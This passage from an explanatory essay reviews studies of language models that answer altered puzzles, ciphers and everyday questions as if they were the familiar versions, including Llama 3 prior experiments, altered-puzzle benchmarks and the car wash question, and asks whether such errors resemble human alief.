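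McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. One is that the prior may affect each step of the reasoning, because the reasoning is itself generated text. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) examines that possibility in models that write out their reasoning. It uses shift ciphers because the number of steps can be separated from the frequency of the task. A shift of 13 takes more counting than a shift of two but is far more common. McCoy and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that probability affects text written during reasoning. The other possible cause is that o1 weighs several lines of reasoning and prefers those that end in a plausible sentence. Either would fit the results, and the team couldn't tell which was at work because o1's reasoning was hidden.

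These figures describe a model from September 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced it. Even a perfect score from a newer model on the original tests would not show that the bias toward likelier answers is gone, since in o1 that bias was clearest on harder items and in the length of its reasoning.

### Whether Llama 3 had the answer

Shifting each letter of "infidel" forward by one gives "jogjefm". Llama 3 decoded all seven letters correctly, one at a time, but then gave the word as "infield". In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) use this example to introduce the question of whether a model computes what it needs for the correct answer and then gives a more likely one.

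Misreading the cipher can't explain "infield", because the correct letters were already in the text. But joining letters into a word is a separate task for a system that writes in tokens. The correct word starts with the token "inf", but Llama 3 wrote the more probable "in", then "field". If it joins letters unreliably, the prior could have decided the outcome at that step. So this example is closer to alief than "own" is, but it doesn't rule out that simpler explanation.

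Zhang and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on three tasks where the prior tends to cause errors: counting identical letters, decoding shift ciphers and forming acronyms. The model often counted correctly when the number of letters was a multiple of ten, but it scored 0% at most other lengths. They also used two control tasks, multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a requested number of letters. The possible answers to those are all so rare in ordinary text that the prior barely favors one over another.

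Their simplest intervention was to add "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt, with slightly longer wording for the cipher. They also fine-tuned the model, training it a little further on each task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Llama 3 8B | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 11.5 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Told not to rely on prior knowledge | 49.2 | 34.5 | 46.3 |
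| Fine-tuned throughout | 37.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Fine-tuned in the best single layer | 72.3 | 99.4 | 99.9 |

The added sentence contains no information about how many letters are in a list or how to make an acronym, so the large gains on those two tasks are good evidence that Llama 3 could already do more than its usual answers showed. The sentence may have weakened the prior, or it may have made the model work more carefully in general, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. The sentence made almost no difference on the cipher.

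These gains also count against alief, because an error that goes away after a short reminder is more like Ben's lapse about the closed bridge than a shudder on the Skywalk. But about half the counting answers were still wrong after the reminder, and it is still unclear whether those errors are alief.

#### Finding layers that track the prior

A network like Llama 3 processes text in a series of layers, 32 in this case. Each layer revises an internal record of the text, and a final step converts the last layer's record into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies that final step to an earlier layer's record, which shows roughly which tokens would score highest if the network stopped there.

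For the cipher, Zhang and colleagues first measured the prior. They asked Llama 3 to guess the decoded word before it saw any cipher text, and recorded its scores for the first tokens of a large set of seven-letter words. Then they gave it the real questions, read each layer's scores with the logit lens, and checked whether the layer ranked the candidates in a similar order to the blind guesses. They used the same approach on the other two tasks.

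In most layers, the ranking matched the prior to a statistically significant degree on either every question or none. Zhang and colleagues infer that the network might hold knowledge of the correct answer separately from the prior. This is suggestive at best, because a correlation doesn't show that a layer causes the errors. The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, so it could miss a prior there.

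#### What fine-tuning changed

The fine-tuning was light, using a method called LoRA that adds a small set of adjustable numbers and leaves the original network unchanged. Zhang and colleagues trained the model on 2,000 to 8,000 examples, 50 times each. They also made sure that no answer in the test had appeared in training, so a model that correctly counted 43 letters had not been trained on any question whose answer was 43.

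After fine-tuning, the jumps at multiples of ten disappeared. Counting accuracy fell as the lists got longer, as one would expect from a system that actually counts but sometimes makes mistakes. Fine-tuning helped much less on the two control tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removed the influence of the prior and let the model use information it already had.

That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Keeping the answers separate shows that the model didn't memorise them. It could still have learned a better way to count or join letters, since thousands of examples are enough to teach a simple procedure. The control tasks also improved somewhat, so the training did teach something, and multiplication may just be harder to learn from so few examples. The single-layer result comes from whichever layer performed best, so it doesn't show that the layers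 tracking the prior were the ones that needed to change.

Other methods failed to find the answer in a simple form. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to read it from the network's internal activity. The probes did well when the same answers appeared in training and testing, but their accuracy fell to about 0% on new answers, so the probes had apparently learned the task themselves.

Attempts to reduce the prior's influence directly did no better. Other researchers had found a single direction in a network's activity that controls whether it relies on the prompt or on its training. Pushing Llama 3 along that direction gave 9.5% on counting and 3.9% on acronyms, both below the unchanged model's scores. Removing a direction associated with common words raised counting to 19.8% but cut acronyms to 6.7%. These results are mixed for the separation test. Some layers track the prior much more closely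 than others, but on these tasks the team found no simple way to weaken it without disrupting the rest of the computation.

### Known facts against a contrary prompt

Researchers have found simpler controls for a related conflict, in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training. They looked for these controls in the network's attention heads. Each layer has several of these heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

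In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and asked for the capital of Poland. They combined countries and cities into nearly 63,000 prompts. Models gave the memorised answer more often when the country was common in the training text, and also when the false capital was a common city name. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, relied more on memory.

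One head in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters strongly favoured memorised capitals. Multiplying its output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head had a smaller effect, raising memorised answers only to 50%.

This looks like the kind of separation that evidence for alief requires, but the head mostly promotes place names. When Yu and colleagues tried the same change on other kinds of facts, both the memorised answers and those from the prompt became less common. It is also unclear which answer is the mistake. Nothing in the prompt indicates whether the first sentence sets a new rule or is just false, so a model that answers "Warsaw" hasn't clearly broken an instruction.

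The prompts in *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) make it clearer which answer is correct. One reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", so the correct next word is "Google". GPT-2 small (117 million parameters) favoured the redefined answer in 96% of 10,000 cases. Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters favoured the real answer in 30% of them. That share rose with the similarity in meaning between the two answers, to almost 45% for the most similar pairs.

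Two attention heads in GPT-2 contributed most to favouring the factual answer. They draw on the position of "Google" and lower its score, whereas Ortu and colleagues had expected such heads to raise the score of "Apple". Making the heads attend to that position five times as strongly raised factual answers from 4% to 50%, and disabling both heads cut them to under 1%. In Pythia, strengthening three heads' attention in the same way raised factual answers from 30% to 50%.

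So at least in GPT-2, much of the support for the familiar answer comes from these two heads, which earlier work had already identified as suppressing copying in general. The conflict that Ortu and colleagues traced is therefore not quite between a habit and a rule, because a model can copy "Google" from the previous sentence without understanding the word "Redefine". They kept only the items on which the model gave the real fact when there was no false statement. This showed that the model knew the familiar answer, but testing for alief requires showing that it knows the rule.

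A later study, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the main findings but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) also found heads that affect which answer wins, across different sentence structures. Many of the heads that promote the fact carry information about its subject area, much like the geography head in Pythia, and strengthening particular heads may not be a general way to bring facts back. If larger models spread this work over many heads, a component that carries the habit will be harder to isolate, though it may still exist. The clearest separation so far comes from a model with 117 million parameters.

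## Altered classic puzzles answered as the originals

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In an altered version, the five people are already dead and the one on the other track is alive. Pulling the lever would kill somebody and save nobody, so the right answer is not to pull it. Models that get this wrong usually give an answer that fits the original, saying the bystander should pull the lever because five lives count for more than one.

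This question is easier to follow than a cipher, and unlike everyday questions with an unstated condition, it includes the fact that matters. But the wrong answer still has at least three possible explanations. The model may have overlooked the word "dead", noticed it but treated it as a typo, or accepted that the five people were dead and then answered as if they were alive. Only the third explanation would make the model resemble the visitors on the Skywalk, who have no doubt that the glass is safe.

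### Misguided Attention

The dead-people version comes from *Misguided Attention* (2024), a public collection of altered puzzles, riddles and paradoxes by the GitHub user cpldcpu. Some alterations make a puzzle trivial. In one, a farmer with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage only has to get the goat across the river. In another, the cat is already dead when it goes into Schrödinger's box. Other alterations make a puzzle impossible, as when the solver has to measure exactly 4 litres with a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug.

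According to cpldcpu, models mistake the altered puzzles for the originals because the originals are so common in training text. The notes to the collection compare this to the Einstellung effect in psychology, in which people apply a routine learned for a familiar kind of problem even when it doesn't suit the one in front of them. The notes also mention answers that alternate between two conflicting lines of thought. Such answers would be especially relevant to alief because they would show the habit and the rule in the same text, but cpldcpu doesn't report how often they occur.

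Models have improved at these questions. In January 2025, cpldcpu described steady gains, especially from OpenAI's o1 models, which can correct an early mistake as they reason. Another user later rewrote the test code and ran it on models as recent as GPT-5.2. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 50.1% without written reasoning, compared with 30.3% for the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test was informal, and timeouts lowered some scores, but it suggests that the failure has become less common but still occurs.

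### Altered problems with a check on perception

To tell whether a model overlooked a condition or ignored it, researchers need evidence that the model registered it. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) looked for that evidence in models' answers to 164 altered problems.

The mathematical part started from 90 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition, and 130 of the hardest problems in MATH500, a standard test set. GPT-4o mini generated five altered versions of each, 1,100 in total. A stronger model, o4-mini, filtered out versions that were contradictory, unsolvable or too similar to the original, and a person with mathematical expertise checked the rest. After both checks, 84 versions remained.

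The other 80 questions, called PuzzleTrivial, alter ten classic puzzles so that the answer becomes obvious. In one, there is a rumour that one of 12 identical coins is heavier, and the model is asked which it is, even though the prompt includes the fact that they are identical. In another, a new car arrives at an infinite parking garage that is only partly full. Where an alteration allowed several answers, the team added an instruction such as "find the simplest valid solution".

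Jang and colleagues compared reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts. Some pairs were the same model with its extended reasoning switched on or off, while others, such as DeepSeek R1 and V3, were related models. Even the non-reasoning models received a request to reason step by step. GPT-4o mini then read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judged whether the model had registered the altered condition. This allowed the team to calculate a second kind of accuracy:

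accuracy when registered = correct answers that registered the condition / all answers that registered the condition

The table shows percentages for PuzzleTrivial.

| Model | Extended reasoning | Registered the condition | Correct | Correct when registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 84.2 | 67.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 96.3 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | Off | 86.2 | 64.5 | 74.2 |
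| Qwen3-235B | On | 97.4 | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Off | 80.0 | 54.0 | 66.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | On | 97.3 | 50.6 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 94.1 | 65.9 | 70.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 94.1 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Off | 89.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | On | 79.7 | 52.8 | 65.9 |

With reasoning on, the smaller Qwen3 model registered the condition in 96% of its answers but got only 38% of those right. With reasoning off, it registered the condition less often but was right far more often. But reasoning made no difference to Gemini, and QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model, beat its non-reasoning relative by 38.4% to 30.2%.

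The measure of perception is also rough. The judge was instructed to accept any part of the answer that resembled any step of the correct solution, which is a loose test of whether a model had understood the condition. A non-reasoning model's whole answer may also fit within 15 paragraphs, in which case the judge sees the final answer too. A correct answer will then nearly always count as having registered the condition, which inflates the last column for those models. Plain accuracy doesn't have this problem, and on that measure the Qwen3 models still lost more than 25 points with reasoning on.

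The mathematical scores mostly show the same pattern. On the altered AIME problems, turning reasoning on lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 20.8% for Qwen3-235B and from 50.7% to 46.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But two of the six sample problems that Jang and colleagues print have wrong answer keys. One key counts −1 as a real solution of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, although −1 makes the denominator zero. The other gives 1/36 as the smallest positive value of a fraction that can be as small as 1/84. A model that reasoned carefully would be marked wrong on both, so the puzzle scores are better evidence.

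### The infertile rabbits

Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle begins with one young pair of rabbits. Once a pair is old enough, it produces another pair every month, so the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. In Jang and colleagues' version, the starting pair is permanently infertile, so the number of pairs stays at one.

A non-reasoning model answered this correctly. A reasoning model dismissed the condition's literal meaning as "trivial", inferred that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and reverted to Fibonacci growth.

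The model discussed the condition but replaced "permanently" with "temporarily", and Fibonacci growth does follow from the replacement. So it didn't accept the condition and then ignore it. Visitors to the Skywalk don't persuade themselves that the glass is missing, so on the face of it this is a misreading and not an alief. The familiar solution may still have caused the misreading, as a nervous visitor might start to see cracks in the glass. We can't tell from the written reasoning, because it doesn't show why "temporarily" seemed plausible.

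Jang and colleagues sort such failures into three kinds:

- Interpretation overload: the model keeps finding new readings of a clear question and may switch between them partway through.
- Input distrust: the model assumes that the question contains a typing error, a mistranslation or some other mistake.
- Partial instruction attention: the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more prominent ones.

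The rabbit answer fits interpretation overload best. The clearest example of input distrust is an altered version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another. The question includes a statement that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem, but the model treated this as a typo and solved the original puzzle. Jang and colleagues don't report how often each kind of failure occurred.

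To track how the familiar solution enters an answer, they split each answer into paragraphs and used textual similarity to decide whether each paragraph was closer to a solution of the original problem or of the altered one. Accuracy held up until roughly 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, then dropped sharply. In wrong answers from reasoning models, that share grew as the reasoning went on.

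If a model drifts towards the familiar solution as it writes, stopping it early should help. The team tested this with Qwen3-32B. In a separate test, they added hints to the model's text saying that the problem had no typos and that the model must follow the instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
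|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 29.6 | 72.8 |
| Reasoning stopped at 2,000 tokens | 51.5 | 28.7 |
| Best of three hints | 42.7 | 75.7 |

Stopping early improved performance on the altered problems but badly hurt it on the originals, which need longer reasoning. This fits the idea of drift, though the altered problems may just need less reasoning. Longer reasoning isn't always harmful, since o4-mini's score on the altered MATH500 problems rose from 26.5% to 38.5% when the team raised its reasoning effort from low to high.

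The hints are more useful for telling the explanations apart. If the model made most of its errors because it suspected a typo, telling it that there were no typos should have prevented most of those errors. The best hint prevented some, but the model still got 57% of the altered AIME problems wrong. Distrust of the input therefore seems to explain only part of the failure, although the faulty answer keys make it unclear how much is left to explain.

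### PHANTOM RECALL

Results for reasoning models were different on a larger set of hand-altered puzzles. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) changed the constraints, numbers or other details of 25 classic puzzles to make 149 variants with new answers. Most of the variants were deliberately easy. They use "phantom recall" to mean confidently repeating a memorised solution, or its justification, where it no longer fits.

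Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested eleven models. According to three human judges, o3 solved 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 48.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 46.3% and GPT-4o 29.5%. Five smaller open models ranged from 22.1% for Mistral 7B to 49.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers describe the best models as close to perfect on the original puzzles but don't publish those scores, so the exact drop is unknown.

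The reasoning models did better in PHANTOM RECALL, but most of those in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* did worse. PHANTOM RECALL compares models such as OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, which differ in much more than reasoning, while *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* compares Qwen3-32B with its reasoning on and off. Even in PHANTOM RECALL, the advantage wasn't uniform. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 variants that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but it missed 25 that the older model solved.

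The team also looked for where the reasoning went wrong. They took 50 answers from the open models, treated each sentence as a step, and divided each step into a premise and a conclusion. About half the steps were sound. Among the faulty premises, 24% to 27% rested on too little evidence, 21% to 23% were unsupported assumptions, and 18% to 22% misrepresented a clue. Others carried an earlier error forward or derived an assumption wrongly. GPT-4o did the classification at scale, and its labels matched those of human annotators in about 71% of cases.

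A model can misrepresent a clue because it overlooked the change, or because it took the change for a typo and silently corrected it. The categories describe the faulty reasoning but don't show whether the model had read the puzzle correctly.

A stricter prompt helped somewhat. It told the models to read the problem twice, work step by step and check the answer against the question, and not to use memorised solutions, assumptions about unstated information or "standard" interpretations. Accuracy rose by 4.7 points for Llama, 10.1 for InternLM and 6.7 for Qwen (from 49.7% to 56.4%). The closed models improved by about 10%.

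Models still made many errors even when explicitly told not to use memorised solutions, which resembles the persistence that Gendler describes. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because the detailed figures come from small models that may have been unable to solve some of the puzzles with any prompt.

### Disguising a familiar puzzle

If resemblance to a famous puzzle causes these errors, hiding the resemblance should reduce them. Gema and colleagues found some evidence of this using 812 trivial questions that imitate well-known paradoxes. One question describes a room of n people in which there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are (one).

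The models often began their written reasoning by noting that the problem resembled the Birthday Paradox, then tried to apply the paradox's mathematics. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate the longer they reasoned.

Gema and colleagues also inserted other mathematical puzzles into many of the questions as distractions. These made models less accurate on ordinary counting questions. On the paradox questions, however, they tended to make models more accurate when the prompt set the amount of reasoning, and the effect was largest for o3. The team suggests that the distractions made the paradox harder to recognise, which let o3 answer the actual question.

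This is good evidence that surface resemblance triggers the error, because a merely confused model should do worse with more clutter. But it doesn't show whether the model noticed the difference, or how it interpreted it. A model that writes that a problem "resembles" the Birthday Paradox could have missed the final question, or inferred that the user must have meant to ask something harder.

### Overlooked, corrected or ignored

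Published answers to single puzzles sometimes show more than the scores. In one classic puzzle, three ants stand at the corners of a triangle, and each picks a direction at random and starts walking along the edge. The ants avoid a collision only if all three go the same way round, which happens in two of the eight combinations of directions, so the probability of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide and the probability is 0.

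Mukhopadhyay and colleagues print three models' answers to this version, and all three are 3/4. Two models gave each ant a free choice of direction and didn't mention the changed wording. They probably overlooked it, although a model could also correct the wording without writing that down. The third model wrote that it was interpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so it had evidently noticed the wording and corrected it.

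A puzzle about lions comes closest to showing that models accepted a fact and then ignored it. In the altered version, a condemned man must choose between a room of raging fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. In the original riddle, the lions haven't eaten for three years, so they are dead. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all repeated "three days" and still answered that the lions would be dead, or at least too weak to be dangerous. One suggested in passing that the lions might have gone without food for much longer, but none called "three days" a mistake.

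The puzzle is poor. Its printed answer is the room of fires, apparently because the fire is in a fireplace. But whichever room is safest, three days without food doesn't kill a lion, so the models' explanation makes sense only in the original riddle. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues don't report asking the models separately whether a lion can survive that long without eating, and a model could repeat "three days" without understanding what it implied.

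The same distinction limits what the Qwen3 scores can show. A model counts as having registered the condition "permanently infertile" whether it interprets the phrase to mean something else or accepts the condition and then fails to use it. The 38% accuracy after registering the condition therefore doesn't show how many errors were of each kind.

### Whether assuming a typo is reasonable

People make mistakes when they type, and a helpful reader often corrects them silently. Whether a model should do the same depends on how likely a mistake is compared with a deliberate change.

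Suppose that 1,000 users send a version of the ant puzzle, and that 990 want the original while 10 have altered it on purpose. If one in 500 of the first group writes "the clockwise direction" by accident, and one in ten of the second group writes it deliberately, the phrase appears by accident in about two messages and on purpose in one. With these invented numbers, an accident is about twice as likely as a deliberate change, so 3/4 is a sensible guess. The phrase is also odd, because nobody needs to pick "randomly" when there is only one direction.

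The phrase "permanently infertile", however, is hard to type by accident. Suppose that only one in 100,000 people who wanted the original puzzle would write it. With the other numbers unchanged, a deliberate alteration is then about 100 times as likely as a mistake. Nobody types "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" by accident, so treating that sentence as a typo is unreasonable on almost any assumptions.

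Even when the user has probably misstated the puzzle, a model can state its assumption, as one did with the ants, or answer both versions. Whether or not its correction is reasonable, the model's answer follows from its view of what the user meant. If that view is wrong, the failure resembles a mistaken belief, and alief isn't needed to explain it.

### Results from 2026

Recent models still make these errors when they answer without extended reasoning. *The Riddle Riddle* tested nine models on 30 pairs of riddles, each consisting of an original and an altered version. In one original, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, and the answer is simply that there are four people. Each model answered every item ten times, and 100 adults answered six items each. Recall of an original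 riddle was associated with lower accuracy on its altered version.

| Percentage correct | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

About 91% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that wasn't there. People more often made the opposite mistake of missing the tricks in the original riddles.

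Claude and Gemini could both complete 43% of the original riddles almost word for word when given the first 40% of each, yet Gemini did far better on the altered versions. Memorizing the original riddles therefore isn't enough to cause the failure. Something else about a model, perhaps its later training, affects whether it relies on the memorized version when the riddle has changed.

One objection is that expecting a trick is rational, because text that looks like a riddle nearly always contains one. Some of the altered questions keep the ending "How is this possible?", which invites a clever answer. The paper replies that the models failed to evaluate the content, whatever we call the process. That is a fair defence of its claim that the models reason inflexibly, but the objection still matters for alief, because a model that expects a trick for good statistical reasons may just have formed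 a wrong expectation about the question. People who saw the same wording mostly avoided the error, so the wording doesn't force it.

There is less evidence about current models that do use extended reasoning. *GIM* (2026), a test whose problems combine several kinds of thinking, includes an altered river crossing. The traveller weighs 60 kg and the raft can carry 70 kg. The wolf and the goat weigh 10 kg each, and the cabbage and an added dove weigh 1 kg each. The dove reduces the load by 5 kg when the traveller holds it. The original puzzle takes seven crossings, but this one takes only three because the traveller can use the dove to carry the wolf and the cabbage together, then return for the goat.

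At their highest reasoning settings, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark averaged 79.6% of the marks on this problem. That is a good result, especially for Claude and GPT-5.4, which failed most of the altered riddles without extended reasoning. But this is a single problem graded with partial credit, and the average doesn't show whether the models lost marks by giving the familiar seven crossings or by getting the weights wrong.

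## The car wash question

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. The post soon reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and drew 943 comments, according to Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The company Opper AI then put the question to 53 models. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only five answered correctly in repeated trials.

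Unlike an altered puzzle, the car wash question doesn't state the fact that decides the answer, which is that the car has to be there. The familiar pattern is a rule of thumb about walking short distances, which is closer to everyday human habit than a misquoted proverb is. But a wrong answer could also more easily be a simple oversight, because a model that recommends walking may have the knowledge that a car wash needs a car and never apply it.

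### The distance sweep

Li and colleagues studied the question on five Qwen models from Alibaba and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI. All seven are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the researchers ran them themselves and got exact probabilities. They added "Final:" after the prompt and compared the probabilities of "WALK" and "DRIVE" as the answer, without letting the model write anything first. The score is the log-odds of walking, so a positive score means "WALK" was more probable.

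With the car wash 100 metres away, six models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores from +2.2 to +13.8. Only GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving, which it did in every wording, with an average of −2.4. Results were similar for a petrol station 50 metres away and a tyre shop 80 metres away. The tyre question is poor, though, because its official answer is to drive there on a flat tyre, which the team's larger benchmark lists as a mistake.

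The team then placed the car wash at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same with a coffee shop. It makes sense to walk to a coffee shop that is near and drive to one that is far, but driving to the car wash is right at every distance.

Comparing the two curves distinguishes two ways in which the need for the car could affect the answer. It could gate the decision, so that distance stops mattering once the car has to be there. The car wash curve would then be flat and below zero. Or it could only shift the decision:

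car wash score at a given distance ≈ coffee score at that distance + a fixed shift

All seven car wash curves fell with distance, much as the same models' coffee curves did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97. Each averaged between 2.0 and 10.1 lower than its model's coffee curve. In the table, each gap is the car wash score minus the coffee score.

| Model | Coffee, 10 m | Car wash, 10 m | Gap at 10 m | Average gap | Car wash distance at which driving first wins |
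|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −13.9 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −8.8 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −6.0 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −3.5 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −3.7 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −1.9 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −3.0 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B shows how a mere shift can produce the right answer. It scores +0.9 for coffee 10 metres away, so "WALK" is about 2.5 times as probable as "DRIVE". Adding its average shift of −2.5 gives about −1.6, which makes "DRIVE" about five times as probable. The measured score was −2.1. The need for the car shifts GPT-OSS-20B's score nearly as much, by −2.0, but that model starts at +4.6 and so still favours walking. The larger model is right mainly because its preference for walking was weak to begin with.

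Qwen3-4B is the opposite case. It has the largest average shift of all the models, which multiplies the relative probability of driving by more than 20,000, yet it favours walking until the car wash is a kilometre away. As with "fonder" and "heavy", a large effect leaves the answer unchanged, which fits the plain account of overrides.

The shift is not quite constant, however. A high correlation means that the two curves rise and fall together, but the gap between them can still change. For Qwen3-8B the gap is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9, and in five of the seven models it is wider at 10 metres than on average. In those models, the need for the car seems to count for somewhat more when the car wash is close, though this still isn't gating.

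Unlike the car wash question, the coffee question neither requires a car nor mentions one, and the word "car" may by itself make "drive" more probable. There is a hint of this in another of the team's tests, in which they replaced parts of the car wash question. Changing the distance moved every model toward driving. Changing the goal, for instance from washing the car to buying a coffee, mostly had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. If the goal matters so little while the words "car wash" remain in the prompt, part of the shift may be word association. Li and colleagues draw only a qualitative conclusion from this test, because the size of the effects depended heavily on the replacement wording.

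Some of these models normally write out their reasoning first, so an immediate one-word answer may understate what they can do.

### Right answers that come from caution

A model that recommends driving may have recognised that the car needs to be at the car wash, or it may recommend driving whenever somebody asks, as the safer answer. The two kinds of model would answer differently only when the car isn't needed, for example when the user is going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

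Li and colleagues therefore compare two versions of each question. In the Active version the hidden requirement applies, and in the Removed version one edited fact has taken it away. They define selectivity as

S = p(Active) − p(Removed)

where each p is how often the model picks the more demanding option, such as driving, in that version. A model that always drives has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does a model that always walks. A model that drives only when the car is needed has a selectivity of 1.

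To measure this, they built CORE-100, a set of 100 everyday scenarios. In one, the Active version involves a couch too heavy to carry, and the Removed version replaces it with a lamp. Five people judged every version, and the team kept a scenario only if at least four agreed on the better action and the edit changed which action was better. Ten models then answered each version seven times by choosing between two labelled options. The table shows six of the models.

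| | p(Active) | p(Removed) | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement that applied, so it would get full marks on an ordinary test. But it also picked the demanding option in 18% of answers when no requirement called for it, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. This drops it from first to fourth among the ten models. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the demanding option in both versions.

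The size of the distortion follows from the definitions. Average accuracy over the two versions is (1 + S)/2, and the usual score exceeds it by half the difference between the two kinds of error:

p(Active) − (1 + S)/2 = ½ [ p(Removed) − (1 − p(Active)) ]

For Claude Opus 4.6 this comes to ½ (0.18 − 0) = 0.09, and for GPT-5.4 to ½ (0.31 − 0.08), or about 0.11. All ten models applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones, so the usual score was too high for all of them.

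DeepSeek V4 Pro was the only model to exceed the human figure of 0.87. That figure is optimistic, because the same people's ratings decided which scenarios stayed in the set. Choosing the demanding option unnecessarily is also a minor mistake in everyday life. Someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card wastes a little fuel, and the raters made the equivalent choice about 10% of the time. The mistake matters here because it shows that a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the relevant fact.

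A model could also answer correctly without using that fact. Li and colleagues collected the CORE-100 answers in July 2026, five months after the question became famous. By then "drive" may have become a familiar answer for any model whose training included the discussion. Such a model would be following a learned pattern when it answered correctly, much as models facing altered riddles looked for tricks that weren't there. Li and colleagues accept that exposure to the question may have inflated the Active scores, and argue that the paired versions partly correct for it.

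They make no claim about what happens inside the models. When they call an answer right for the wrong reason, they mean only that the model gives the same answer after the reason for it is removed. The distance curves relate only inputs to outputs, so they don't show whether one part of the network handles distance and another handles the car.

### Objects that have to come along

To test whether the car wash question was just a single unlucky example, Li and colleagues also wrote a broader benchmark of 500 prompts and ran it on 14 models. The models averaged 84.2% on the 142 prompts with a hidden requirement. Their accuracy was only 61.5% when the requirement was presence (some object has to be at the destination). It ranged from 82% to 93% for the other kinds of requirement, such as that a tool can do the job or that a shop is open.

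Scores on presence varied widely: Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.1%, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 60%, and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. In 19 scenarios the team wrote strong, medium and weak versions of the misleading cue, such as a car wash 50 metres away, ten minutes' walk away or two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% to 84.3% as the cue weakened. A shift would produce this result, because the same push toward driving succeeds more often against a weaker pull toward walking.

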